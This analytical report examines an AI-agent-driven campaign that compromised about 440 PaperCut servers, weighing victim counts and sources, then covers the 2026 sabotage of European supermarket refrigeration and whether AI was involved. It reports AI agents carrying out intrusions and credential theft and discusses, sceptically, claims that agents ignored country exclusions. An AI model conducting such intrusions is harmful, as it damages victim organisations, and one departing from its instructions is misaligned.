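Help Net Security also names Russia among the excluded countries with victims, which looks like an error unless it had information that it didn't mention. A Russian victim would be striking, given the attacker's probable language, but GreyNoise's table doesn't list one. The table appears complete, since its 48 rows match the 48 countries in GreyNoise's text and add up to exactly 440. GreyNoise does not appear to have removed a Russian victim later, because the 10 September version of its post, from the day before Help Net Security's article, has the same figures. The writer may have confused the countries in the table with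 the list of countries to avoid, where Russia comes first.

GreyNoise treats the 20 cases as an example of "Agents Gone Wild" and says it is uncertain why the agents deviated. With that wording, GreyNoise assumes that the agents were at fault. Neither GreyNoise nor Blackpoint has published a record of an agent receiving the list and then attacking a country on it, which would be needed to show that the agent disobeyed.

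There is reason to doubt that an agent disobeyed the exclusions, because Blackpoint found that an ordinary program applied them. The program looked up each server's country and removed servers in the excluded countries. If it worked, an agent would receive a list without those servers and would have no exclusion to apply. The 20 servers must have passed through the filter by mistake or bypassed it.

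Late changes to the exclusion list could account for many of the 20 victims. Blackpoint's files show the attacker adjusting the exclusions as the campaign went on. Cambodia and Sri Lanka, which were not among GreyNoise's 28 countries, came off the active target lists at some point, and GreyNoise counted three victims there. A later instruction told the agents to keep Brazil, South Africa, Nigeria and Zimbabwe out of new lists. Those four countries had 16 of the 20 victims.

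The later instruction is odd, because all four countries had been on the exclusion list since 31 August. The attacker may have taken them off for a while, or the filter may not have covered every list. Perhaps the attacker noticed victims in South Africa and Brazil and told the agents to stop. The published account gives no time for the instruction, so the break-ins could have come before or after it.

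The timing does little to explain the victims in the 28 excluded countries. The attacker broke into the first victim 35 minutes before excluding those countries, but that victim was in Australia, which was never on the list, and the mass attack did not start until the next day. The earlier tests on servers in Africa also came before the exclusions, but they could explain only a few of the African cases, and only if GreyNoise counted those servers as victims, which seems unlikely.

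Wrong location data is another possible explanation. GreyNoise says the attacker looked up countries in a free database that matches internet addresses to places, and such databases contain errors. An organization's server may also be in a different country from its offices, so GreyNoise could have listed a company under the country where it is based while the attacker's filter used the location of its server. This might well explain the single cases in China, Kazakhstan, Namibia and Pakistan. Nine separate errors about South Africa seem less likely, unless the database was wrong about a whole block of addresses there.

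An agent could also have caused the failure without ignoring any instruction it could see. The project kept rebuilding its target lists and adding servers from new sources. If an agent wrote a new program for this and left out the country filter, excluded servers would have returned to the lists. Adding a new feature had already undone one working fix, so this kind of mistake is plausible, and a human programmer could have made it too.

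Faulty handling of the lists most likely explains the 16 victims in the four countries that the attacker had to exclude again. Twenty of the 28 countries had no recorded victims, but some of them may have had few PaperCut servers to attack. Without knowing how many vulnerable servers the excluded countries had, one can't say whether the filter stopped nearly all of the unwanted attacks or only some.

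## How many organizations were compromised, and how badly?

GreyNoise counted at least 440 compromised PaperCut instances at 395 named organizations. Most of these organizations did not lose control of their whole network. The attacker harvested credentials on about two-thirds of the servers but became domain administrator at only 12 organizations. These figures come almost entirely from researchers who watched the attacker, rather than from victims, so they depend on what the researchers could see.

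### How outsiders could count the victims

GreyNoise's sensors are computers that the company puts on the internet to attract attackers. *99 IPs but a C2 ain’t one*, a later GreyNoise post about a different campaign, compares them to honeypots, or decoy computers, though the company considers its own network more varied than that. Nobody has a legitimate reason to log in to a decoy, so any attempt is suspicious. By 31 August, GreyNoise had been tracking the PaperCut attacker's main server for almost two months because of the attacks on other companies' products.

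The count can't have come from decoys alone, because a decoy records only what an attacker does to it, not whether the same attacker got into a school in Canada. GreyNoise must have had another source, because its timeline includes events visible only on the attacker's side, such as when the attacker was asked for permission to continue. Its summary of the campaign does not name that source. In the later post, GreyNoise says only that it combines sensor data with "additional novel sources and methods".

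The same post gives an example of this. The attacker in that campaign had broken into a server and used it as a relay, and stolen data and results piled up there. Some of the files contained victims' internet addresses, which let GreyNoise identify and notify many of them.

The PaperCut attacker was similarly careless, leaving open folders that held notes, attack logs and bundles of data about victims. Blackpoint Cyber and Hunt.io examined these folders, and GreyNoise may have read some of the same files.

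So the three companies' findings are not independent. When Blackpoint and Hunt.io agree, it may only be because both read the same text written by the attacker. The best independent evidence is the break-in that Blackpoint stopped, but that is a single case.

Records like these can also be incomplete or wrong. According to GreyNoise, the attacker launched the mass attack through a second server, but Hunt.io found exposed files on only one. Any results stored only on the second server would be missing from the files that Blackpoint and Hunt.io read. An early version of the attacker's program could also record false successes, and GreyNoise does not explain how it checked for them. The 280 instances with harvested credentials are probably the most reliable part of GreyNoise's count, since stolen data is harder to record by mistake than a successful connection.

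The count also leaves out victims of other attackers, such as the late-August intruders. Nobody has published a total for all break-ins that used these two flaws.

PaperCut has not confirmed GreyNoise's findings. On 10 September it added a link to GreyNoise's list of indicators, which are file names and other traces that customers can look for on their servers. It warned that it had not independently verified third-party indicators and that they did not come from reports made to PaperCut. The company did not dispute the count, but it was in a poor position to check it because PaperCut NG and MF run on customers' own machines, and PaperCut says it has limited insight into them.

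### From 440 print servers to 12 whole networks

The table below uses GreyNoise's figures. The last column is the total minus education, and the percentages are shares of the compromised instances in each column.

| What the attacker achieved | All sectors | Education | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised the PaperCut instance | 440 | 204 | 236 |
| Harvested credentials | 280 (64%) | 129 (63%) | 151 (64%) |
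| Took operating-system or domain secrets | 147 (33%) | 67 (33%) | 80 (34%) |
| Became domain administrator | 12 (3%) | 7 (3%) | 5 (2%) |

The attacker could still run commands on the 160 instances where GreyNoise recorded no harvested credentials. That was serious for the servers' owners, but it was less useful for reaching other computers than stolen credentials would have been.

GreyNoise's summary doesn't define "operating-system or domain secrets". They are presumably the protected secrets that Windows keeps for its own use, such as the passwords that a computer and its background programs use to log in to the organization's network. Some of these can be more useful to an intruder than one employee's password because they may give access to other machines.

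The 12 organizations in the last row were much worse off. GreyNoise found that every method the attacker used to become domain administrator ended with copying the organization's central credential database. At a school, that database could cover every teacher and pupil with a login. Cleaning or replacing the print server would not make those credentials safe again.

The attacker may have been able to take over more than 12 networks. Defenses hindered the attacker at some organizations, but the attacker left others alone for days, and GreyNoise can't know what would have happened if the attacker had tried harder. The figure also leaves out anything that happened after GreyNoise's last observation. An organization whose credentials had been stolen by early September could have lost its whole network later without appearing in the table.

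The United States had the most compromised instances, with 98, followed by the United Kingdom with 59, France and Spain with 31 each, and Canada with 24. The United Kingdom and Canada had the most domain administrator cases, with three each, while the United States, France, Belgium, Portugal, Germany and South Africa had one each. The American case must be the high school that GreyNoise mentions elsewhere in its post, since the table lists no other American case.

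The attacker took operating-system or domain secrets from 10 of 12 compromised instances in Taiwan but from only one of 11 in Singapore, even though the attacker had harvested credentials on 10 of those 11. The Singapore servers may have had something in common, such as a supplier or security product. GreyNoise does not discuss the difference, and a dozen servers are too few to support a conclusion about either country.

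### Instances and organizations

GreyNoise's tables by country and by sector each add up to 440, so they count instances. But the column is headed "Victims", which some journalists took to mean organizations. *Хакер использовал сотни ИИ-агентов для атак на PaperCut* (2026), in the Russian hacking and security magazine Xakep, reports 98 affected organizations in the United States. Help Net Security gives "98" and "204" as numbers of victims shortly after giving the number of organizations, so it is unclear whether these figures count organizations or instances.

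*AI-Orchestrated PaperCut Attack Compromises 440 Servers Across 48 Countries* (Ticong, 2026) correctly reports 204 compromised systems in education. *Assisté par des centaines d'agents IA*, from the French technology site Clubic, correctly reports 31 hacked instances in France.

The mistake is small, because an organization normally has one PaperCut Application Server. At the campaign's overall ratio of instances to organizations, the 98 American instances would belong to about 88 organizations, and the 204 education instances to about 183.

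Even the number of organizations is a minimum, because GreyNoise says there were other real victims that it could not link to a named organization. These may be the 15 instances marked as unattributed in its sector table. If so, the 395 named organizations had 425 instances between them, and there could be up to 410 organizations in all. But GreyNoise could also mean that the unnamed victims are in addition to the 440 instances.

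The table covers 47 countries rather than 48, because one of its 48 rows is Puerto Rico, a territory of the United States.

### The missing Australian case

GreyNoise's timeline and country table seem to contradict each other. According to the timeline, the attacker became domain administrator at the first victim, in Australia. The table lists 15 compromised instances in Australia, including eight with harvested credentials and four with operating-system or domain secrets, but none in which the attacker became domain administrator.

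An arithmetic error in the table doesn't explain this, since the cases in the other countries add up to exactly 12. GreyNoise could have left the first victim out, which would make the true number 13. It could also have listed the victim under another country. For example, a company based in Britain or Canada might keep a PaperCut server in its Australian office, and the timeline might give the server's location while the table gives the company's home country.

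The takeover times slightly favor the second explanation. GreyNoise says the slowest successful takeover lasted 144 minutes. The first victim's took about 140 minutes according to the timeline, whose later entries look rounded to the nearest five or ten minutes. These could well be the same case, which would mean GreyNoise did include the first victim among the 12, but the match might also be chance. Either way, the error affects one organization and leaves the share at about 3%.

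### Why the other counts differ

Blackpoint and Hunt.io published numbers that seem to conflict with GreyNoise's, mostly because the companies were counting different things.

Hunt.io found 1,005 hosts (computers with an address on the internet) in the attacker's pool of possible targets. GreyNoise's timeline probably refers to the same list, which the attacker drew up before breaking into anyone. The title of Hunt.io's article refers to victims in more than 45 countries, but its key findings describe these as the countries where the possible targets were located.

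The 517 targets that Blackpoint found in one run on 1 September had passed more checks than the servers in the larger pool, but the attacker had not necessarily broken into them either.

Blackpoint's file of 291 failures from the same day is easier to misread, because an attacker and a victim would define failure differently. In 161 cases, more than half, the attack ran but did not produce the expected result. In 56, the server did not accept a change to its settings. Twelve attempts timed out, and two failed for other reasons. In the remaining 60, the attacker ran commands on the server but then failed to create an administrator account. GreyNoise would probably count those 60 servers as compromised because the commands ran.

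Subtracting 291 failures from 517 targets leaves 226, which is close to GreyNoise's figure of more than 223 compromised systems by the end of 1 September, but the match may be a coincidence. Blackpoint does not say that all the failures came from the run with 517 targets, and at least 60 of them were failures only by the attacker's definition.

The same difference affects the records from 3 September. By then the attacker had removed finished targets and those that offered no useful route into an organization's user accounts, leaving 398. The attacker had marked 367 of these as failed or incomplete. The other 31 had passed earlier stages, but the attacker still lacked one kind of credential from them. The attacker counted a target as complete only after a series of later steps, including confirming administrator access and collecting information about the organization's accounts. An organization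 could therefore be "incomplete" in the attacker's notes and still be among the victims GreyNoise counted. The 398 remaining targets and GreyNoise's 395 organizations are close in number only by coincidence.

Hunt.io also found logs of 2,165 attempts, but only five confirmed interactive sessions, which are live connections that let an intruder send a command, read the reply and send another. The ratio of sessions to attempts, about 0.2%, greatly understates the attacker's success rate. The attempts include many retries against the same servers, and the attacker also used more than one tool to run commands and collect their output without opening an interactive session.

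Hunt.io also found that 45 targets had live connections back to the attacker when it captured the files. This figure matters more for the victims, because such a connection lets the attacker use the compromised machine as a relay to reach other computers inside the organization that are not open to the internet. The count covers only that moment, so other machines could have had such connections earlier and lost them, or acquired them later.

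The files also contained data on 46 Windows domains, the groups of computers and accounts that organizations manage together. An intruder can learn a domain's name and collect information about its accounts without being its administrator, so the attacker may not have controlled all 46. The figure is therefore compatible with GreyNoise's 12.

GreyNoise's figure of 440 compromised servers is still the best available. The other numbers measure different things. They don't show that the figure is badly wrong, but they don't independently confirm it either.

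### Why schools were hit most

Education accounted for 204 of the 440 instances, or 46%. The next largest named group, which combined retail, other commercial businesses and professional services, had 38. Government had nine, healthcare eight and finance six.

GreyNoise thinks the campaign was opportunistic and that the large number of schools probably reflects who buys PaperCut. Other descriptions of the software's users support this. watchTowr lists education first among PaperCut's main markets, followed by government, healthcare and other large organizations. *PaperCut warns of hackers using printer management software flaw in attacks* (Greig, 2026) lists universities, corporations and governments.

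The attacker's files point the same way. Among the programs for sorting targets, Blackpoint reports none that picked out schools.

The table above also shows little sign that the attacker worked harder on schools after breaking in, as one with a special interest in them might have. Once the attacker was on a server, schools lost credentials at almost exactly the same rate as everyone else. Schools accounted for seven of the 12 domain administrator cases, but with so few cases, that could easily be chance.

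A better test would compare the victims with all PaperCut servers that were open to the internet and vulnerable on 31 August. If about 46% of those servers belonged to schools, the customer base would fully explain the schools' share of the victims. A much lower figure, like 20%, would mean that something else, such as slower patching, made schools more likely victims. No published source gives the percentage of those servers that belonged to schools.

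Twenty-five of the compromised instances belonged to IT service providers and companies that sell or manage printers. The attacker harvested credentials on 17 of them. These breaches might also put customers at risk, because an IT provider may hold passwords for its customers' systems. None of the companies that traced the campaign has reported the attacker moving from a provider to its customers.

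### After the break-ins

GreyNoise worked around the clock with incident-response companies to notify victims. Before publishing on 15 October, Hunt.io gave the victim data it had recovered to the national incident-response agencies of the affected countries, which were to notify organizations in their own territory. Some victims were probably notified twice. Neither company says how many victims it reached, and the owners of servers that GreyNoise couldn't identify would have been hard to warn.

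By 10 September, PaperCut was reporting that new compromises had "slowed considerably over the past week". By then, most of its customers had installed a patch or put their Application Server behind a firewall, but attackers were still targeting servers with neither protection.

PaperCut also described a "second wave" of attacks, in which the intruders' behavior after breaking in was more sophisticated than in the first days. The AI campaign had a prepared sequence of further steps for each target, which fits that description, and the timing also matches. But PaperCut does not say who was behind the second wave, and other attackers were using the same flaws by then.

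The attacker's purpose is still unknown. GreyNoise thinks that, apart from passing access on to other criminals, the attacker may have planned to use it directly to steal data or to deploy ransomware, which locks an organization's files until it pays. GreyNoise adds that earlier PaperCut break-ins have led to extortion.

Hunt.io found that the attacker had packaged information and access from compromised machines for reuse. This would suit someone who sells access, because a buyer could start work at once. It would be just as useful to an attacker who planned to return, or who wanted AI agents to continue the job in a later session, so it doesn't show whether the attacker was selling access.

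No victim seems to have come forward publicly by early December 2026, and GreyNoise, Blackpoint and Hunt.io did not name any. There are no known arrests or ransom demands linked to the campaign. GreyNoise's total of 440 has apparently not changed since September, although the company promised to report updates as needed.

Three months without a public ransom demand is weak evidence that the victims escaped further harm. Organizations that pay often keep quiet about it, and a buyer of stolen access might wait before using it. Investigators might never trace a later attack on one of the 395 to PaperCut, especially if the intruder logged in with a password stolen in September.

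## What happened to the refrigeration at about 700 French supermarkets?

On the night of 11 to 12 October 2026, attackers set refrigeration equipment at about 700 French supermarkets to defrost without stopping. The damage was visible by morning. Food spoiled, some cabinets caught fire and sprinklers flooded at least one storeroom. On 9 November the French government blamed a cyber unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and Iran rejected the accusation the next day. Articles from before 9 November that describe the culprit as unknown are out of date on the French attack, but it is still unknown who carried out the similar attacks that followed in other European countries.

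### How a supermarket controls its fridges

A refrigeration controller reads a temperature sensor and switches the cooling on and off to keep a cabinet at the temperature staff have set. A supermarket has many of these controllers, linked by a management system that lets one person see and adjust them all, as Hindustan Times' *Europe supermarket cyberattacks* explains. Kevin Tellier, an engineer at the French security company Synacktiv, told the news agency AFP that most supermarkets in the West run this system from a password-protected web page.

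Fridges routinely defrost themselves because ice builds up on the metal parts that cool the air, and the fridge cools less well as the ice thickens. The controller pauses the cooling at intervals and warms the metal, often with a heater, until the ice has melted. The pause is normally short enough for the food to stay cold, but if defrosting never ends, the equipment keeps heating the food.

Shops put these systems online for practical reasons. Infosecurity Magazine's *French Supermarket Cyber-Attack Impacts More Refrigeration Controllers* reports that European rules require them to keep timestamped temperature records and to have an alarm for abnormal rises. Contractors also use the connection for maintenance, and some insist on it in their contracts, according to Montana Public Radio's *France accuses Iran of cyber 'sabotage' in fridge attacks* (2026). Many stores ended up with a login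 page that anyone on the internet could open, although none of these purposes requires one.

Bill Moore, head of the industrial security company Xona Systems, told The Business Times that refrigeration systems in shops are also often 10 to 15 years old, from a time when few people worried about attacks on them. Updating them can be slow. Tellier said that with some systems a technician has to carry a USB stick to each device, according to Yeni Şafak's *French supermarkets hit by cyberattack on refrigeration systems*.

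### The night of 11 to 12 October

Charles Dezon, who manages an Intermarché supermarket in Gradignan, in southwestern France, told Le Monde that the attack had probably started at about 11 p.m. Nobody at the store knew until 4 a.m., when a delivery driver found the stockroom flooded. The cold room had reached 50°C and set off the sprinklers. ITPro's *French fridges hacked in country-wide supermarket attack* quotes his account.

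An alarm should have sounded long before the sprinklers went off, but the Paris prosecutor's office later said that the attackers had disabled the warnings meant to sound above a certain temperature. They had also started abnormal defrost cycles with no end, the office said, according to CBS News' *Iran behind France grocery store refrigerator and freezer hacks, prosecutor says*. Some warnings still got through, including at another Intermarché, in Normandy, where monitoring staff told the manager early that morning about irregular temperatures. His freezers were at 40°C when he arrived.

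Most accounts give a temperature of 50°C. Los Angeles Times' *France blames Iran for last month's cyberattack on supermarket fridges* (2026) adds that temperatures stayed there for about six hours. Le Monde reported that attackers had changed freezer settings at a store near Bordeaux from −22°C to 150°C, but the freezers did not necessarily get that hot. It also reported 80°C at one store, apparently as a measured temperature rather than a setting.

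The prosecutor's office counted roughly 20 fires. A joint report by French intelligence and cybersecurity agencies counted at least 15, according to The New Arab's *France accuses Iran of cyberattack on European fridges*.

Accounts differ on whether there was a second night of attacks. Libertad Digital's *Francia, "inquieta" por el ciberataque a supermercados aunque niega problemas de suministro* (2026) cites a Le Monde report of a smaller round in the early hours of 13 October. In that account, the first night's attacks hit controllers from the Danish company Danfoss, and the second night's hit controllers from Dixell, a brand owned by the American company Copeland and less common in France. But the prosecutor, Laure Beccuau, said in a statement quoted in Blick's *Des hackers iraniens soupçonnés d'avoir ciblé des supermarchés* that the attacks on both brands happened on the night of 11 to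 12 October. The attackers may have returned to Dixell equipment after a first attempt, or some stores may have noticed the damage a day late.

On 12 October the Dutch chain Albert Heijn also shut down systems at several distribution centers after an attempted cyberattack. Some news reports cover this alongside the French incident, but nobody has established a link.

### Where the figure of 700 comes from

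On 13 October, one day after the stores found the damage, France's economy and finance minister, Roland Lescure, told parliament that the attack had affected about 700 of the country's 10,000 supermarkets, according to The Korea Times' *Cyberattack targeting refrigeration systems hits 700 supermarkets, French gov't says* (2026). Earlier estimates had been closer to 500.

The chains released their own counts piecemeal. Boursorama's *Des supermarchés français touchés par une cyberattaque inédite de leurs installations frigorifiques* includes several that AFP collected on the first day, and other outlets added more.

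| Chain | Stores reported as affected |
|---|---|
| Intermarché and Netto | At least 300 (about 150 in one report) |
| Carrefour | 80 |
| Coopérative U | 80, "fewer than 100" or "more than 100" |
| Monoprix | About 30 |
| E.Leclerc | "Several" |

Sources disagree on how many Coopérative U stores were affected, but the lower figure is better supported. The group's chief executive, Dominique Schelcher, said 80 of its 2,000 stores were affected, which fits the chain's first-day statement of fewer than a hundred. Gulf News' *French retailers forced to discard fresh, frozen food after refrigeration systems hacked* gives the higher number but attributes it only to "retailer figures".

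Including 80 for Coopérative U, the available store counts add up to about 490, close to the early estimate of 500. Lescure's figure of 700 could still be right, because the Intermarché count is a minimum and the total excludes E.Leclerc stores. It also excludes stores of the Casino and Metro groups, which Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Après le sabotage des systèmes frigorifiques, les infrastructures industrielles françaises* (2026) lists among the victims without store counts.

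Hindustan Times later gave a range of about 350 to 700 stores without explaining the lower number. It may come from a smaller count for Intermarché's parent group, Les Mousquetaires. Mediafax's *Parola era data zilei* reports about 150 stores for the group instead of 300, which would bring the chains' total down to about 340. The higher figure has better support because the group itself gave it to several news organizations.

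Schelcher said most of the 80 affected Coopérative U stores had kept their refrigeration running, and only some had to throw products away. The official French report of November says the attackers targeted 700 commercial sites, including small butchers' shops, a slaughterhouse and food factories as well as supermarkets. The number of supermarkets where food spoiled is therefore probably below 700, but nobody has published it.

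### What the attack cost

The most common estimate of the losses is "tens of millions of euros", but news reports disagree about whose losses it covers. The Los Angeles Times presents it as the loss that the Intermarché chain reported for itself. ITPro says that Intermarché's head, Thierry Cotillard, gave the figure on television for losses across the whole country. The second version is more likely, because The New Arab, carrying a Reuters report, also describes a supermarket owner's estimate of the national total, and Libertad Digital cites industry sources who give the same figure for all the chains together.

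Losses varied widely between stores. Jérémy Beziaud, the Intermarché manager in Normandy, threw out €3,000 worth of products and had his equipment running again the same day. Two stores in Haguenau, in Alsace, reported losing about €270,000 between them, according to Mediafax. The total for 700 sites would be about €2 million if each had lost as much as Beziaud's store, and about €95 million if each had lost the Haguenau average. A national figure in the tens of millions is plausible, but it is an estimate, and it is unclear how much of it covers repairs and lost sales.

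Stores may have to bear much of the cost. Intermarché said on the first day that insurance does not cover this kind of incident. Stores threw away some of the food as a precaution, because they can't sell food that has been warm for an unknown time, even if it looks fine. Beziaud said he discarded all his fresh food for that reason.

Shoppers did not face a general shortage. Lescure told parliament that affected stores were already receiving new fresh products, but he also called the attack a blow to the heart of France's food security. Some of Les Mousquetaires' refrigerated cases were still out of service that day, according to Hindustan Times' *Cyberattack targets refrigerators at French supermarkets*.

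### How did the attackers get in?

The official explanation changed within ten days. On 12 October, people close to the prime minister told AFP that ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency, had identified a flaw in software from a Danish company. Lescure told parliament the next day that the first findings pointed to a security gap at Danfoss. This seemed plausible because researchers had recently disclosed flaws in Danfoss refrigeration software.

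Vincent Strubel, who heads ANSSI, then rejected that explanation before a Senate committee on 21 October. According to Tom's Guide's *Après la cyberattaque des supermarchés, les experts craignent le pire*, he said the attackers had benefited from basic failings, such as weak passwords and refrigeration equipment directly reachable from the internet, and had not used the published flaws. ANSSI had advised against exposing industrial systems in this way since 2014, but the agency has no power to impose such rules on supermarkets' refrigeration, as Laurence points out in *Cyberattaque des frigos*.

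Danfoss put more emphasis on the age of the equipment. It said attackers had compromised obsolete models that could no longer get updates, as well as some devices with outdated software. Both accounts can be true of the same store, but they describe different problems. Old software matters most if the attackers used a flaw in it. If they guessed a password, a new controller with the same password would have been just as easy to enter.

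Danfoss and ANSSI also each had past advice to defend, since Danfoss had long told customers to replace old systems and ANSSI had long warned against exposing them. Strubel's account deserves more weight because his agency was investigating the attack and he contradicted what the government had said earlier. The prosecutor later said the attackers took control through web interfaces, which fits Strubel's account but doesn't rule out a flaw, since someone could use one to get past a login page.

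Unit 42 considers it unconfirmed how the attackers first got in, and Outlook India wrote on 6 November that the precise method had not been publicly established. Strubel described several weaknesses but did not say which one the attackers had used at each store. There may have been more than one way in, since the roughly 700 sites involved several makes of equipment and many contractors.

The clearest example of a weak login is a refrigeration site that intruders entered on 2 November, after the French attack. Ransom-ISAC, a group that shares information about cyberattacks, found that the site's controller still had the factory login. "The attackers needed no vulnerability," its analyst wrote, as quoted in Help Net Security's *Hackers abuse refrigeration controllers to send spam and route proxy traffic*. Ransom-ISAC found no evidence connecting the two attacks, so the November case shows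 only that such an attack can work.

### How many controllers could outsiders reach?

Forescout, a company that tracks connected devices, found nearly 5,000 Danfoss systems reachable from the internet in the week before 2 November, three weeks after the French attack had made the danger obvious. After a new wave of attacks on 2 November, the security company Rapid7 counted nearly 1,000 still online. Hindustan Times reported both figures.

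Many owners evidently disconnected their equipment, or their internet providers blocked it, but part of the difference between the Forescout and Rapid7 counts probably comes from how the companies counted. They may have searched for different models or recognized them by different signs, so subtracting one count from the other doesn't reliably show how many systems were disconnected in those few days. A third company, Censys, reported on 5 November that the number of exposed controllers in the affected Danfoss, Copeland and Dixell product lines had fallen by 53%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA, FBI Urge Action to Protect Industrial Refrigeration Networks* (2026). A fall from 5,000 to 1,000 would be 80%.

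A scan shows that a controller can be reached from the internet, but not whether it is vulnerable. Some of the 5,000 systems may have had strong passwords and current software. Claroty, an industrial security company, found 2,765 exposed units of one current Danfoss model, but nobody has linked that model to the French attack.

Exposure is still a risk, because a safe device can become unsafe when someone finds a new flaw or a contractor sets a weak password. The security company SecurityScorecard also found Copeland controllers that intruders had apparently been using to send spam and relay internet traffic. A shop has no reason to investigate this kind of misuse if its fridges are working normally.

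Some owners left equipment online after October without knowing it was exposed, according to Daniel dos Santos, Forescout's head of research. Others may have decided that replacing a system would cost more than an attack.

### The second wave and the blood banks

In the early hours of 2 November, fridges and freezers warmed up in other European countries. The first reports came from Belgium, Luxembourg and Sweden, soon followed by Finland, Ireland, Estonia and the Netherlands. The total rose as more stores checked their equipment. Unit 42's count of more than 100 sites covered at least ten countries besides France. *Iran rejects France's 'baseless, one-sided accusations' on fridge cyberattack* (2026), an AFP report in Khaleej Times, put the number of countries at 11 or more.

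The November wave was smaller than the French one but spread much more widely. Carrefour Belgium had 15 affected stores. Luc De Laet, who owns a Belgian chain of butchers' shops, was woken at 3:30 a.m. and found the fridges at one shop set to 18°C, an ordinary room temperature, and about €15,000 of meat ruined. Freezers in Sweden and Estonia were set to 50°C, as in France. Danfoss confirmed that its products were again involved.

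The French Blood Establishment, which runs the country's blood banks, had a more alarming case at the same time. Someone had tampered with equipment from one of its suppliers and raised the temperature limits and defrost settings in cold rooms at three sites. Staff noticed in time, moved some of the blood to other storage, and lost none. KJZZ's *Health intel-sharing group warns industry in wake of cyberattack* (2026) reports that the blood service described the tampering in a press release on 3 November. Outlook India was therefore wrong when it said three days later that there was no confirmed breach of healthcare refrigeration.

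Infosecurity Magazine wrote that the cold rooms went to 110°C. This was probably the setting rather than the actual temperature, because the blood would not have survived anywhere near that heat. Much depended on someone noticing quickly, since donated blood is harder to replace than a supermarket's fish.

### American stores and an official warning

The earliest suspected case in the series became public only after the French attack. In August, refrigeration failed at six or more commissaries, the grocery stores on US military bases, and food spoiled overnight. Reuters reported on 29 October that the Pentagon was treating the failures as suspected hacking. Army criminal investigators are looking into them, but the Pentagon has not officially said that a cyberattack took place. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the Pentagon considers Iran a suspect.

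If the August failures were an attack, operators elsewhere missed two months of warning. The warning would have been harder to recognize at the time, because freezers usually break for ordinary reasons and, with only six stores affected, each manager could have blamed a local fault.

European authorities responded quickly once the French case became public. CERT-FR issued an alert on 12 October that named the Danfoss, Copeland and Dixell product families. After the November wave, the European Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency issued a joint statement on 4 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Cyber Threats to Refrigeration Systems*.

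CISA, the FBI and the US departments of health, agriculture and transportation issued the American warning on 5 November. Its title was "US Government Partners Urge Hardening Industrial Refrigeration and Cold Chain Monitoring Systems", according to Food Processing's *Feds Warn U.S. Grocers About Refrigeration Cyberattacks in Europe*. The agencies said that attackers were going after such systems worldwide, and a CISA official, Chris Butera, told every organization that depends on refrigeration to assume it could be a target. The agencies named no culprit. They said only that attackers may enter through software flaws as well as weak configurations, which doesn't contradict Strubel's account of what happened in France.

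### France accuses Iran

On 9 November, France formally attributed the October attack to Shahid Kaveh, which it describes as a cyber unit of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot called it the first large-scale cyberattack aimed at sabotage on French soil. He summoned the Iranian ambassador and said France would seek European sanctions. The Paris prosecutor opened a judicial investigation into the unit's leader and two deputies and requested international arrest warrants. The United States and Iran had been at war since February.

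French officials gave several grounds for the accusation:

- The attackers' computers and network connections had also served to scout other industrial equipment, in a way that investigators associate with Shahid Kaveh.
- The method resembled the unit's earlier operations.
- Investigators found traces of Farsi, and internet addresses that led to devices in Iran.
- A propaganda channel that France links to the unit carried claims about the attack from 13 October.

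The last point conflicts with news reports from October and early November that nobody had claimed the attack. Journalists may have missed the channel or not taken it seriously.

Some of these clues are stronger than others. An attacker who wanted to frame Iran could plant Farsi words or route traffic through Iranian devices. The method is weak evidence by itself, because logging in to an exposed control page takes no special skill, with or without AI. Tellier said a 15-year-old could have done it. Tom Hegel, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, said before the attribution that an intruder of this kind "leaves almost nothing behind" and that a teenager and an intelligence service would look much alike. The shared infrastructure is harder to fake, but its value as evidence depends on how France knows who controlled it. Reuters said it could not establish exactly how the French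 reached their conclusion.

Other evidence makes the accusation more credible. Three people told Reuters that Microsoft had privately tied Iran to the October attack at least two weeks before France did so publicly. Microsoft declined to comment, and it isn't known whether its analysts worked from separate evidence. The incident-response company Profero also attributed an earlier attack, on an Israeli food-processing plant, to a wing of the Revolutionary Guards. The group that claimed that attack released a video with a taunt in French in early October, shortly before the supermarkets were hit. France says this group is a front for Shahid Kaveh.

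The same official report accused the unit of attacking several small French hydroelectric plants, with "moderate effects". That would suggest the unit was interested in industrial equipment more broadly, not only in food.

Iran's foreign ministry rejected the accusations on 10 November as "baseless and one-sided" and said a government unable to manage the temperature of its own refrigerators was trying to blame foreigners. Six days later a ministry spokesman, Esmail Baghaei, blamed an Israeli disinformation campaign, according to The Tribune's *Iran blames Israeli "disinformation machine" for French fridge-hack*. Neither reply addressed the technical evidence in any detail.

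France's accusation covers only October. It does not include the attack on the blood service, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *France Blames Iran for Supermarket Fridge Hack*. UA.News' *France links attack on supermarket freezers to Iran* reports that by late November nobody had officially attributed the attacks in the other European countries. The New Arab's headline, which refers to "European fridges", is broader than France's accusation.

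Iran is an obvious suspect for November too, given the similar targets and methods, but other groups had also been attacking refrigeration systems. Forescout counted more than 20 confirmed attacks on such systems in 2026 and linked many of them to pro-Russian activist hackers. Danfoss has said that as early as 2022, attackers targeted supermarkets in Russia and Israel that used its obsolete controllers. Two pro-Russian groups, NoName057(16) and Z-Pentest, claimed responsibility for the supermarket attacks on 4 November. Investigators have not confirmed the claim, and such groups have good reason to take credit for an attack already in the news.

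## Was AI used against the refrigeration controllers?

No public evidence shows that the attackers used AI against the French supermarkets or in the November attacks elsewhere in Europe. Hindustan Times reported in early November that investigators had not said whether AI played any part in either wave. France accused Iran on 9 November, but the clues listed in The Straits Times' *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks*, such as the traces of Farsi, concern the attackers' identity and would look the same whether or not they had used a language model. Ten days later, Eurasia Review reported that there was still no known public evidence that AI agents were involved, and there seems to have been no official finding of AI use by early December.

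### Why people suspect it

Much of the suspicion comes from timing, since AI agents had broken into hundreds of PaperCut servers only six weeks before the fridges warmed up. Varun Chandrasekaran, an assistant professor of electrical and computer engineering at the University of Illinois, told Rediff News that it was unclear whether AI was responsible, but that such incidents had increased as AI advanced.

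That is a reason to ask whether AI was used, but it is weak evidence about any single attack. Incidents could also have increased because of the war with Iran, or because pro-Russian activists had taken an interest in refrigeration. Attackers were already targeting Danfoss controllers in 2022, before anyone had AI agents like those used in the PaperCut campaign.

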